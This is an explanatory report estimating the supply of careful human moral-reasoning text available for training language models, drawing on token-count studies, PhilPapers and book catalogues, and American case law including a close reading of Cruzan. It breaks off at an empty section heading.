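# How scarce is high-quality human writing about ethics and careful moral reasoning?

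## What counts as careful moral reasoning, and how text is counted

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from examples, most of which people wrote for other people. From these examples a model learns grammar, facts and a good deal about what people value. In some of them the writer thinks a moral question through, but in many more the writer only states an opinion. Whether high-quality writing about ethics is scarce depends on how much of the careful kind exists, how much of it model developers can get, and whether that is enough for a model to learn from. Answering these questions requires a unit for measuring text and a test for careful moral reasoning.

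### Tokens, training, stock and growth

Developers measure training text in tokens. A token is often a whole common word and otherwise a fragment of a longer one. As a rule of thumb, a token in English averages about three quarters of a word, so 1,000 words make about 1,330 tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research group Epoch AI, uses 0.8 words per token, which gives 1,250 tokens for the same 1,000 words. This six percent difference is small compared with the other errors in this subject.

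*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti et al., 2025) describes the books that Harvard Library digitized as part of the Google Books project. The collection has 1,075,899 volumes in more than 250 languages, or about 250 billion tokens. Training sets typically contain 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), so the largest of these are about eighty times the size of the Harvard collection.

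Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token of a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. This process repeats across trillions of tokens, and nothing in it marks one passage as wiser than another. Later, in fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions, to shape how it behaves.

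Developers can also train on the same text more than once, with each full pass called an epoch, so it is easy to confuse the amount of text a model has processed with the amount that exists. Our World in Data (2026) counts each item once, so a learner who goes through 100 bird photographs five times still has 100 photographs. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, write the relation as D = U × N, where U is the number of unique tokens, N the number of epochs and D the total number of tokens the model processes. Ten passes over 100 million unique tokens give a D of a billion, but U, the quantity that matters for scarcity, is still 100 million.

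The stock is the amount of a given kind of text that exists at one time, and growth is the amount of new text of that kind that people write per year. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages used in many training sets, holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month. The monthly figure doesn't measure growth, because a page collected today may be ten years old. The web's actual growth is hard to estimate. In the full technical paper behind Epoch AI's 2024 study, Villalobos and colleagues use internet traffic, dead links and the number of users to estimate it at between 0 and 10 percent a year.

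### Deliberation, verdicts, rules and mentions

Moral deliberation is text in which a writer raises a moral question, weighs reasons on more than one side, and explains the resulting judgment. A moral verdict is a statement that something is right or wrong, with little or no supporting reasoning.

A school caretaker discovers that a colleague has been sleeping in the boiler room since he lost his flat. The colleague is two years from his pension and begs the caretaker to keep quiet. Should the caretaker report him? Here is one reply:

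> Yes, report him. It's against the rules and there are children in that building.

And here is another:

> The boiler room worries me more than the broken rule. If there is a fire at night, nobody will know he is down there, and your silence will have helped to kill him. But if you report him tonight, he will probably lose his job, his pension and any hope of a new flat, and so far he has hurt nobody. I don't put much weight on the children, since he is up and working before they arrive, as he has been for years. I think you owe him help, but not silence. I'd get him out of that room tonight, onto your own sofa if necessary, and ring the housing office with him in the morning. If he goes back, I'd tell the head. If he has a heater running down there and won't leave, I'd tell the head now.

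The first reply is a verdict with two brief reasons, both on the same side. The second is deliberation, and would still be if it had ended with "report him tonight", because it shows the reader more of the reasoning behind its conclusion.

Two other kinds of text are easy to mistake for careful moral reasoning. A moral rule, such as "staff must report anyone on the premises after nine", gives a general instruction and considers no case. A great deal of other writing only mentions ethics, as in "The governors reviewed the school's ethics policy in March." Searching for words like "ethics" or "moral" therefore doesn't measure the supply of moral deliberation, since it would catch the sentence about the governors and miss the second reply, which uses neither word.

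In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 datasets used to test models. They distinguish moral judgment, the evaluation of an act or situation, from moral reasoning, the reflective process that leads to it. They also split each dataset into scenarios and labels, and the labels are normally just verdicts. They warn that rudeness is not the same as wrongdoing, and that some well-known datasets blur the two. Nine of the 45 datasets name an ethical theory without defining it, and eight more give no theoretical basis.

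Verdicts and rules are plentiful. One of these datasets, Scruples, holds 625,000 judgments on 32,000 real-life anecdotes. Another, Social Chemistry, holds 392,000 rules of thumb, some about everyday matters like running a blender at five in the morning.

### Criteria a reader could apply

Philosophers' accounts of reasoning provide usable tests for telling it apart from mere opinion. In *Moral Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003, revised 2018), Henry Richardson defines reasoning as explicit thinking in which someone, responsibly guided by an assessment of the reasons, tries to reach a well-supported answer to a well-defined question. He says a moral reasoner has to notice that a moral issue has come up, sort the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones, deal with conflicting considerations, and stay open to changing her mind. Moral reasoning in this sense aims at deciding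 what to do, so an article on whether moral facts exist is about ethics but is not moral reasoning.

A second set of tests comes from people who grade machines. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models*, put ethical dilemmas to seven language models and scored the answers on five dimensions:

- Analytic quality is the clarity, rigor and coherence of the reasoning.
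- Breadth is the range of perspectives, affected parties and principles that an answer takes in.
- Depth is how thoroughly the answer explores underlying principles, causes and implications.
- Consistency is whether the same reasoning and decision come back when someone asks again.
- Decisiveness is the ability to reach a clear and well-justified decision, quickly and directly, when considerations compete.

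Analytic quality, breadth and depth apply easily to human writing. Consistency across repeated answers does not, because an essay gives only one answer, so a reader can check only whether it contradicts itself. Decisiveness applies partly, because an essay is better for reaching a clear judgment, but how quickly the writer reached it doesn't matter.

Put together, the two accounts suggest four conditions that a reader could check on the page:

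1. The writer poses a moral question definite enough to answer.
2. The writer picks out the facts that matter morally, and not only those that favor one party.
3. At least two considerations pull in different directions, and the writer deals with the conflict instead of dropping one of them.
4. The writer reaches a judgment, or explains why none is available, and a reader can follow the path to it.

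The reasoning is better still if the writer also says what would change the answer, as the second reply does with the heater. Plenty of good moral writing leaves this out, so it is a sign of quality rather than a requirement.

Two careful judges applying these conditions would agree less than one might hope. Some philosophers, called particularists, hold that there are no defensible moral principles, only reasons that depend on the case. A particularist would be happy with the second reply, but a judge who thinks that reasons must be general might object that it never states a principle. Philosophers also disagree about "weighing". W. D. Ross thought of moral life as a set of duties that can override one another, and wrote of a balance between them. John Rawls instead described adjusting principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit together. As Richardson argues in the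 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are good grounds to doubt that moral reasoning is only a matter of comparing weights. The third condition therefore has to allow for different methods.

Careful moral reasoning can end undecided. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied Paris who had to choose between staying with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, and leaving to join the Free French. If neither claim overrides the other, an honest essay about him may end without a verdict, and a grader who rewards decisiveness will mark it down. A grader's own moral theory can also affect how they score breadth. For example, whether someone intended a harm or merely foresaw it is central in some theories and irrelevant in others.

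Much philosophical writing defends a single thesis and raises objections in order to defeat them. Judges can disagree about whether this counts as weighing reasons on more than one side, and that disagreement probably affects the numbers more than any other. It seems fair to count such writing when it takes the objections seriously, but a stricter judge could exclude a large part of a journal.

Automated scoring does not remove these problems. Neuman and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the grader, and scores rose with length. On one set of dilemmas, GPT-4 wrote 529 words and averaged 65.5 out of 100, while a later OpenAI research system wrote 9,765 words and averaged 98. The later system may well have reasoned better, but Neuman and colleagues concede that a model may lose points for being terse. Controlling for word count, however, barely changed the ranking of the seven models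 in their main comparison. A grader with a bias toward length would also favor long-winded human writing. Rubrics, which list specific points that a good answer to a particular case must cover, are more precise.

### Three kinds of scarcity

People who call good moral writing scarce may mean that little of it exists. In that case, people would have to write more to fix the shortage, because buying, scanning or licensing text only gives access to what already exists.

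People who call this writing scarce may instead mean that little of it is accessible, because it is in unscanned books, behind paywalls, in confidential files or in private messages. Harvard began scanning its library's books in 2006, but the public-domain text came out as a training set only in 2025. Private text is a far larger source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed content platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens. They doubt that developers will use much of it, because of privacy, legal risk, low quality and its division among rival companies. Private text presumably includes some of the most careful moral thinking that people put into words, such as long messages between sisters about whether their mother should go into a home.

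People who call this writing scarce may also mean that there is little of it relative to what training needs, which depends on the model as well as the amount of text. Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes on deliberately small amounts of text, between 100 and 400 million unique tokens, and found that the penalty for limited data grew with the size of the model. The same body of text can therefore become scarcer, in this sense, when someone builds a bigger model. Their models were tiny by current standards and trained on general web text, so the direction of the effect is more useful here than its size. The stage of training also matters, because an amount of text that would be negligible in pretraining might be ample for fine-tuning.

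Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides data shortages differently, into shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. Coverage fails when a skill is missing from the data altogether. Its example is a training set full of finished financial models with no record of how anyone built them. Similarly, a training set could hold millions of moral verdicts and still show very little of the reasoning behind them.

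### The formula and the yardstick

For any one kind of writing, a rough estimate takes four numbers:

stock in tokens = documents × average words × 1.33 × share that meets the criteria

An imaginary archive of 10,000 articles averaging 8,000 words each would contain 80 million words, or about 106 million tokens. It would hold 53 million tokens of moral deliberation if half of the material qualifies, and under 11 million if a tenth does.

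The share is the least certain of the four numbers by a wide margin. Catalogues list the documents, a modest sample is enough to estimate their average length, and the conversion to tokens is off by a few percent at most. But no catalogue records which articles weigh reasons on more than one side, so people have to read a sample and judge, and their judgments will differ for the reasons above. They also have to decide whether to count whole documents or only the passages of moral argument. A forty-page court judgment may contain two pages of moral argument, and counting the whole document would then give a figure twenty times larger than counting those two pages.

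Epoch AI's estimates of usable text show how much such a judgment can change the total. In 2022 its researchers put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues put the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion, with a 90 percent interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. The increase came mainly from a changed view of what counts, rather than from growth of the web. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages train models as well as books and papers do, which raised the estimate about fivefold, and that models can be usefully trained on the same text several times, which raised it by a further factor of two to five.

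The 300 trillion figure is the natural benchmark for smaller counts. Villalobos and colleagues calculate it with the same kind of formula as the one above, starting from roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index, 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. These figures give about 440 trillion tokens, while their simulation, which accounts for the uncertainty in each factor, has a median of 510 trillion. They then keep the 10 to 40 percent they judge fit for training and adjust upwards for repetition.

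The formula counts each document once, while the yardstick of 300 trillion tokens includes repeated use. Without that factor of two to five, the yardstick represents perhaps 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text, so moral writing's share of distinct text will be somewhat larger than its share of 300 trillion. "Quality" also has a narrow meaning in this work. One dataset is better than another if a model trained on it performs better, whether or not anyone in it reasons well. The yardstick is still good enough to show how much text a large share would require. One percent of 300 trillion is 3 trillion tokens, which is twelve times the size of Harvard's scanned collection, and all of it would have to be moral deliberation.

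The estimate dates from 2024, and no later one seems to have replaced it. Xu and colleagues still cited it in June 2026 for the claim that computing power is outgrowing the supply of text, and the commentator willdepue also uses 300 trillion in the undated essay *A Stargate for Data*. The closest thing to a recent check is *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, which puts Common Crawl at more than 100 trillion tokens. That is consistent with the 130 trillion that Epoch AI's researchers gave for the same archive. Two years of growth at their upper rate of 10 percent a year would add about a fifth to the total, which is small compared with the estimate's interval, whose ends differ by a factor of ten.

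## Books and articles in moral philosophy and applied ethics

Scholarly ethics is the easiest kind of moral writing to count, because philosophers publish most of their arguments and other people catalogue the publications. The catalogues are much better at listing works than at showing their length or how many are new.

The largest catalogue is PhilPapers, an online index that the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers launched in 2009. It covers journals, books, open archives and authors' personal pages, and hundreds of volunteer editors help sort the entries into nearly 6,000 categories. By April 2024 it listed 2,856,030 books and articles. PhilPapers is mainly a bibliography, so an entry may contain only an author, a title and a journal. In September 2022, PhilPapers reported that fewer than a third of its entries had an abstract and about 13 percent were preprints that authors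 had put online for free.

### The ethics entries

Most ethics entries fall under three headings. Applied ethics deals with practical problems such as euthanasia or fair wages, normative ethics deals with general theories of what makes acts right, and meta-ethics deals with what moral claims are and whether any are true. The 2025 figures below come from PhilPapers' *Categories and Editors*, and the earlier figures come from old copies of the PhilPapers home page.

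| Heading | June 2020 | December 2020 | December 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied ethics | 167,415 | 170,716 | 172,698 | 186,521 |
| Normative ethics | 35,515 | 36,512 | 38,629 | 48,453 |
| Meta-ethics | 13,382 | 14,092 | 14,934 | 18,500 |
| Together | 216,312 | 221,320 | 226,261 | 253,474 |

The three headings hold about 253,000 entries, or nine percent of the index. A work filed under two of them may count twice, so the number of distinct works is probably somewhat lower. But much moral argument is filed under other headings. An article on whether a state may force people to be vaccinated could easily be under social and political philosophy, which has 179,127 entries, or philosophy of law, which has 29,903. All of these headings belong to a larger division called value theory, which has about 609,000 entries without aesthetics. That is a little over a fifth of the index, but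 it is a fair figure for ethics only if nearly all political and legal philosophy counts as ethics.

Bioethics, the ethics of medicine and biological research, accounts for 91,350 of the applied entries, and business ethics for another 22,119. PhilPapers probably misses some bioethics, since doctors and nurses also write about it in medical journals. Google Scholar files bioethics under medicine rather than philosophy. The editor's summary on PhilPapers' applied ethics page suggests that the medical category is the larger one.

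PhilPapers also defines philosophy broadly. Philosopher's Index, its older rival, had 650,000 entries in 2022, a quarter of the PhilPapers total. PhilPapers' list of journals, the *Journal Archive*, includes 5,601 articles from the *Bulletin of the Psychonomic Society*, a psychology journal, and 72 from a botany bulletin of the University of São Paulo. The count for the ethics headings is a better starting point than any percentage of the whole index, because it excludes articles on unrelated subjects such as botany.

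### New works per year

PhilPapers gained about 94,000 entries a year between March 2021, when it had 2,566,283, and April 2024. Clarkson University's *PhilPapers* page, on its library website, still gave a total of 2,800,879 in August 2026, though the index had passed that number by April 2024. Treating this outdated total as current would put growth since March 2021 at only about 43,000 entries a year.

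Even the corrected figure is a poor measure of how much philosophers write. PhilPapers gained 84,000 entries in the second half of 2020 but only 70,000 in all of 2021, when it reached 2,619,441. By September 2022 it had lost 24,000, presumably because editors removed duplicates or bad records. The number of entries under ancient Greek and Roman philosophy fell from 122,577 to 102,180 during 2021, which must also be the result of editing.

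Many additions to PhilPapers are old works. The Philosophy Documentation Center, a partner in the index, says on its *PhilPapers with Full Text* page that it has contributed hundreds of thousands of records. A Polish research center and a Brazilian index donated records in bulk, and another donor supplied links to historical texts. These additions make the index's growth overstate the amount of new writing. But the count also misses some new work, such as articles in journals that PhilPapers doesn't follow and entries that nobody has yet filed under ethics.

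The three ethics headings gained about 37,000 entries between June 2020 and 2025, or 7,000 to 8,000 a year on average. Growth was uneven, with 5,000 entries added in the second half of 2020 and about the same number in all of 2021. Since then, normative ethics and meta-ethics have accounted for half of the increase, although they hold only a quarter of the entries. It seems more likely that their editors caught up with a backlog than that publishing in moral theory suddenly surged.

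A reasonable estimate is 5,000 to 10,000 new works a year, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Journal output offers a rough check. The *American Journal of Bioethics* has published 7,574 articles since 2001, or about 300 a year, many of them short commentaries on a main article. *Bioethics* averages just under 90 a year, and the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* and *BMC Medical Ethics* about 70 each. With *Clinical Ethics*, these journals publish around 560 articles a year. The estimate is nine to eighteen times that number, which is plausible for a field that also includes business ethics, moral theory and books.

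### How long the works are

If a fifth of the 2.8 million entries concern ethics and they average 8,000 words each, scholarly ethics comes to about 6 billion tokens. Counting only entries under the three ethics headings, instead of assuming a fifth, lowers the total to 2.7 billion. The assumed average of 8,000 words also needs checking.

In *Africa-Papers* (2026), a collection of academic papers from or about Africa, a random sample of 100 papers averaged 7,745 words. That is close to 8,000, but the papers come from all fields, so the match may be a coincidence. They also averaged 17,214 tokens, or 2.2 per word, compared with the usual conversion of 1.33. French and Arabic text, references and tables probably explain much of the difference. The usual conversion suits plain modern English, but scholarly text can use many more tokens per word.

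*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) uses 16,917 articles from eight philosophy of science journals, with about 65 million words in all, or 3,800 per article. These figures are best treated as minimums, because the researchers may have counted the words after filtering the text, in which case the full articles are much longer. For part of their analysis, they removed rare words and kept only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The 65 million words include only 23,700 different ones, which is very few for unfiltered text of that size.

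The most useful evidence comes from the Pile, an early public training set that includes full texts from PhilPapers' archive. The *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) lists 33,990 documents and 2.38 GiB of text for this part, or about 75,000 bytes per document. At 4 bytes per token, the figure Villalobos and colleagues use for web text, the average document has nearly 19,000 tokens, or about 14,000 words. According to *The Pile* (2021), the compilers kept foreign-language works and dropped anything under 1,000 characters. Both choices probably raise the average, and dissertations and whole books would raise it much more.

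Even a small share of books greatly raises the average length of an entry. If nine entries in ten are 8,000-word articles and the tenth is a 90,000-word book, the average is about 16,000 words. PhilPapers lists both books and articles but doesn't publish a breakdown by length, so an estimated average of 8,000 words is more likely to be too low than too high.

| Entries | Average words | Total tokens |
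|---|---|---|
| 253,474 (the three ethics headings) | 3,800 | 1.3 billion |
| 253,474 | 8,000 | 2.7 billion |
| 253,474 | 14,100 (as in the Pile) | 4.8 billion |
| 560,000 (a fifth of 2.8 million) | 8,000 | 6.0 billion |
| 609,000 (value theory without aesthetics) | 8,000 | 6.5 billion |
| 609,000 | 14,100 | 11.4 billion |

The second and third rows are the most defensible, and they put scholarly ethics in the index at 3 to 5 billion tokens. At 4 billion, it would make up one in every 15,000 to 38,000 tokens of the distinct public text behind Epoch AI's yardstick. New works add between 50 and 190 million tokens a year, a growth rate of a few percent.

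These totals include work that readers must pay for, and the amount that is free to read is much smaller. If ethics entries are open-access as often as the rest of the index, the free copies contain roughly half a billion tokens. PhilArchive, the open archive attached to PhilPapers, has about 75,250 records, according to a directory of such archives kept by Vanderbilt University Medical Center. If nine percent of those records are about ethics and match the Pile's average length, they contain about 130 million tokens. Philosophy is rare even among openly licensed papers. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text, has over six million scholarly papers, of which 27,518 are in philosophy of any kind.

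### Encyclopedias and old library books

Encyclopedia entries are long and careful, but there are few of them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a free reference work by specialists, the entries on virtue ethics, deontological ethics and consequentialism are between 12,801 and 13,259 words long. Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026) chose these three for *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts* partly because they are so close in length. Each is about 17,000 tokens. The whole encyclopedia, which covers every branch of philosophy, has around 1,600 entries and 33 million tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute as a full-time job would finish it in under ten months.

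It also grows slowly, since authors spend much of their effort revising old entries. *Online Philosophy Resources Monthly Update* (2026), published in June by the philosophy news site Daily Nous, lists one new Stanford entry, on David Hume, and at least nine revised ones, including "Moral Relativism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *What's New in the Fall 2026 PDF Library* (2026) includes "Aristotle's Ethics" and "Death" among the entries with substantive changes. Most of the text in a revised entry is not new, though the entry may be much better than before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a similar free work, lists all its ethics articles on two web pages.

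Old library books are a much larger source. In the Harvard collection that Cargnelutti, Zittrain and colleagues describe, 11.58 percent of the books fall under "Philosophy. Psychology. Religion", the source of the often-repeated figure of 12 percent. This is a share of all the volumes Harvard listed, not of tokens or of the 983,004 volumes in the public release. A small classifier assigned the topics from catalogue information such as title, author and year, without using the books' text. It matched the existing labels for 97.8 percent of 1,000 test volumes, but no librarian reviewed the results.

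If these volumes are of average length, the category would hold about 28 billion of the release's 242 billion tokens. Only a small part of that is ethics. The category is a main class of the Library of Congress system with fifteen subclasses, of which one covers ethics and etiquette and nine cover religion. Nobody seems to have counted the ethics volumes separately. They would contain 1.4 billion tokens if they make up one in twenty of the category's volumes, and 2.8 billion if they make up one in ten. Even the lower figure would be a large addition to the 3 to 5 billion tokens in PhilPapers, although the two sources overlap where PhilPapers lists the same historical works.

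The token count depends on the software that splits the text. The same Harvard books come to 248 billion tokens with the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 312 billion with the one for Mistral's Mixtral. A difference of that size matters less here than not knowing how many books are about ethics.

The books are also old. About 89 percent of the volumes with a usable date appeared between 1820 and 1920. Cargnelutti, Zittrain and colleagues warn that the collection contains racism, sexism and colonial attitudes. A Victorian moralist writing about duty may weigh reasons carefully and still take for granted that wives should obey their husbands. The moralist's work would count as moral deliberation under the four conditions, since they test how a writer reasons, not whether a modern reader would agree with the conclusion. But a billion tokens of such writing may not be worth as much to a model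 as a billion tokens of recent bioethics.

### How much of it is moral deliberation?

Philosophers are unusually good at showing their reasoning. This made it harder for Albayrakoglu and Aydin to compare the content of the three ethical theories with software, because each Stanford entry covers rival theories at such length that the three looked more alike than they are. They wrote twelve rules for cutting the entries down. Some remove comparisons with other theories, and another keeps only the conclusion of an argument that builds up in steps. After these cuts, the measured similarity fell in 23 of 24 comparisons. Someone collecting moral deliberation would want to keep much of what the rules removed, namely the rival views and the steps between premise and conclusion.

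Some model developers value philosophy for the same reason. The *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) describes a small language model whose developers included PhilArchive in its training text because philosophy is "largely evergreen" and offers "high-quality reasoning and explanatory content". They did not test the effect of philosophy separately, so this shows only what they expected of such text.

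There is a strong case for including all scholarly ethics in the count. Even an article on whether moral facts exist states objections fairly and answers them, and a reader could learn from it how to argue about any subject. Theoretical articles also discuss particular cases. A philosopher who asks whether a bad promise still binds has to describe such a promise and say what the person who made it should do.

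But much of this literature doesn't try to settle a moral question. An article on whether a hospital may switch off a ventilator against the family's wishes will normally meet the four conditions, but one on how two of Kant's formulations of the moral law relate to each other normally won't, however careful it is. Most meta-ethics fails to meet them for the same reason. According to PhilPapers' *Normative Ethics* page, many philosophers in that field study theories of what makes acts right, and the key works listed there mostly defend such theories. PhilPapers also lists moral psychology, with 19,547 entries, under normative ethics, and much of that work is about how people make moral judgments rather than which judgments they should make.

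Applied ethics includes a lot of social science. PhilPapers may list a survey of clinicians' views on assisted suicide, for example, which the field calls empirical ethics. Such a survey reports many people's verdicts and perhaps none of their reasons. Encyclopedia entries often set out every side of a debate and leave the reader to decide, so whether they meet the fourth condition depends on how strictly a judge reads it.

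Philosophers also keep writing about the same texts. PhilPapers has 34,579 entries on Immanuel Kant, nearly twice as many as on all of meta-ethics. Many of these explain what Kant meant, and the newest of those will add few moral considerations to the rest. Copies are a smaller problem. An automatic comparison flagged 41,366 of the Harvard books, just under 4 percent, as near-duplicates.

The literature leans towards English and Western traditions. Nearly nine in ten works under PhilPapers' category pages are in English. African and Africana philosophy has 5,472 entries, less than a sixth as many as Kant. Asian philosophy has 53,812, while the history of Western philosophy has 389,145. Part of the imbalance comes from how PhilPapers gets its records. It has as much Polish and Portuguese material as it does partly because people in Poland and Brazil donated it, and philosophers elsewhere may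 have written just as much that nobody submitted. This makes little practical difference to a model developer, because unindexed text is also harder to find and collect.

The 3 to 5 billion tokens are better treated as an upper limit on moral deliberation than as an estimate of it. A generous judge might accept half of applied ethics, a quarter of normative ethics and no meta-ethics, which would leave about 105,000 works and 1 to 2 billion tokens, depending on their average length. A strict judge who accepted only a tenth of all the entries would get 300 to 500 million tokens. These shares are guesses, since no one appears to have read a random sample of the literature and scored it. Counting only the qualifying passages instead of whole articles would lower both figures.

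## Court judgments as a record of moral reasoning

Judges have to decide hard cases that philosophers can leave open, and they usually have to give their reasons. Case law, the body of written court decisions, is also much larger than scholarly ethics, and developers can use American judgments freely because they are in the public domain. However, most case law concerns deadlines, contracts and evidence.

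### How much case law there is

The Caselaw Access Project is the best-documented collection. Between 2013 and 2018, the Harvard Law School Library scanned over 40 million pages of American court decisions, according to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Caselaw Access Project*. infoDOCKET's *Harvard Law School Digitization Project Publishes Nearly 7 Million Court Cases Online* (2024) reports that the pages came from 40,000 books and cover all official, book-published state and federal decisions from 1658 to 2020.

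*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), which describes a large open training set, counts 6,773,632 cases and 13.8 billion tokens in the Harvard material. *The Common Pile v0.1* reports about the same number of cases but 19.4 billion tokens, or 2 percent of its training mix. The 19.4 billion figure includes some cases from another archive, and its compilers seem to have estimated it by dividing the size in bytes by four, while Langlais and colleagues ran a tokenizer over the text. The average case has between 2,000 and 2,900 tokens, depending on which count is right.

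The other archive is CourtListener, which the non-profit Free Law Project runs. Free Law Project's *Legal Data Resources* counts over nine million decisions in it from more than 2,000 courts, including over 99 percent of the precedential case law published in the United States. The project's home page lists over 10 million opinions. One decision can contain several opinions, so the difference between the two figures does not represent a year's growth.

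Langlais and colleagues report 22.6 billion tokens for CourtListener, but that includes court filings, oral arguments and judges' financial records. It probably also overlaps with the Harvard figure, since CourtListener added Harvard's scans in 2024. *Pile of Law* (2022), a legal training set, is a better basis for an estimate. It has 4.5 million CourtListener opinions totaling 10.2 billion words, or about 2,260 words (3,000 tokens) per opinion. At that average, 10 million opinions would hold 30 billion tokens, and at the lower average for the Harvard cases, 20 billion.

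American case law therefore comes to 20 to 30 billion tokens, several times the 3 to 5 billion of scholarly ethics. But it makes up only one in every 2,000 to 7,500 tokens of the distinct public text underlying Epoch AI's estimate.

Growth is harder to estimate. In April 2026 the Free Law Project announced that it would scan 2.5 million pages of newer case law by the fall (Price, *Free Law Project is Scanning America’s Case Law*, 2026). The opinions date from 2018 onwards (Legaltech News, *Free Law Project Announces Initiative to Add Digitized Scans of Case Law*, 2026). If those pages cover everything in the official volumes since then, courts add about 300,000 printed pages a year. If these hold as much text per page as Harvard's, that is 100 to 150 million tokens a year, or less than one percent of the stock.

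But the volumes leave out most rulings by trial courts. *We Have Every Free PACER Opinion on CourtListener.com* (Lissner, 2017) describes a collection of 3.4 million orders and opinions from federal trial and bankruptcy courts, going back to 1960. That averages about 60,000 a year, and the number in recent years is probably far higher. American courts as a whole may well write several hundred million tokens a year.

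Figures for other countries are much less useful. Langlais and colleagues list 24.6 billion tokens of French open data, but these come from the websites of administrative bodies, and they don't count the court decisions separately. Their 65 billion tokens from EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, are legislation rather than judgments. *Pile of Law* does count Canadian opinions separately, but it has only about 11,000, from Ontario and British Columbia, with some 41 million tokens. Courts outside the United States presumably write more than American ones, but the open training sets contain little text that can be identified as theirs.

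### What a judgment contains

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives a deliberately simple description of how a judge decides a case. The judge identifies the legal issue, looks for rules in statutes or a constitution, and reads precedents, the earlier decisions that guide or bind her. She then applies the pattern she finds to the new facts, announces a result (the holding) and gives her reasons. When the precedents support more than one answer equally well, she chooses by considerations such as justice, equity, policy or principle. Moral deliberation should therefore be most common in cases unlike any that came before.

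Some parts of a judgment are closer to moral deliberation than others. The statement of facts can be a good example of picking out what matters, although what matters legally may not matter morally. The issue is often a narrow legal question, such as whether a claim arrived in time. In stating the rule, the judge mostly reports what legislators and earlier judges said. Judges usually weigh the parties' interests when they apply the rule and explain why one party's interest should give way to the other's.

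A dissent, the opinion of a judge who disagrees with the result, is especially useful because it starts from the same facts and argues for a different answer. Few other kinds of writing regularly include the losing argument in full alongside the winning one. The Harvard data separate majority from dissenting opinions, according to infoDOCKET's *Case Law Project Announces Official Launch* (2018), so a developer could extract the divided decisions automatically. Judges also dissent over deadlines and jurisdiction, so someone would still have to pick out the dissents that involve moral reasoning.

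### Majority and dissent in *Cruzan*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990) is about as close as a judgment comes to a debate in medical ethics. Nancy Cruzan crashed her car in January 1983, spent three weeks in a coma and then entered a persistent vegetative state. *American Constitutionalism* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington) describes people in this state as able to breathe and move somewhat, but without signs of significant thought. When her parents learned that the condition was permanent, they asked the hospital to remove her feeding tubes. The staff refused to do so without court approval. Missouri's highest court ruled against the parents, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling five to four.

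Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, assumed that a competent patient has a constitutional right to refuse food and water delivered by tube. Cruzan could not exercise such a right herself, so someone else would have to do it for her. Missouri allowed this only with clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted the feeding to stop. The Court had to decide whether a state may require evidence that strong.

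Rehnquist gives several reasons why it may. A state has an interest in protecting life, and the choice to end a life is personal and final. Some patients have no loving relatives, and some relatives will not act in the patient's interest, so a state may guard against abuse. He also argues that new evidence or a medical advance may still correct a mistaken decision to continue treatment, while a mistaken decision to stop it cannot be reversed.

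The majority also drew an analogy with wills. States refuse to hear oral testimony about what a dead person wanted done with their property, because it invites fraud and family quarrels. A patient who will never speak again cannot contest testimony either, as the LSU Law Center's *The U.S. Supreme Court's Ruling* explains, so the majority thought a state could demand similar protection for her. The Court accepted that her parents would surely qualify to decide for her if the Constitution required states to let families decide, but it held that the Constitution does not require this.

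Justice William Brennan's dissent, which Justices Thurgood Marshall and Harry Blackmun joined, starts from the patient, who "is entitled to choose to die with dignity" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 1990). Brennan argues that a state's general interest in life cannot outweigh her interest in refusing treatment. The state may properly seek an accurate finding about what she wanted, but he thinks Missouri's rule makes such a finding less likely, because it led the courts to discard evidence of her wishes and guarded against only one kind of mistake.

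Brennan then attacks the comparison of mistakes, arguing that wrongly keeping Cruzan alive is also irreversible because every further year in that state takes from her what the right to refuse treatment was meant to protect. The two opinions agree on almost all the facts and on the existence of both interests, so a reader can locate their moral disagreement exactly. They differ on whether continued life in her condition is a neutral position to wait in or a harm in itself.

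Justice John Paul Stevens dissented separately and put more weight on her best interests. Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority but wrote that federal courts should leave the matter to the states. According to EBSCO's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health*, Missouri's courts later found that new evidence justified granting the family's request.

*Cruzan* meets all four conditions for moral deliberation, but the majority opinion does so indirectly. The majority decides who may set the standard of proof for a patient's wishes and how strict it may be, but not whether Nancy Cruzan's parents were right to ask for her feeding tube to be removed. It also doesn't distinguish feeding from more complex treatment, or patients close to death from those who might live for years. A hospital's ethics committee would probably want to discuss both distinctions.

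### How many judgments deliberate about values

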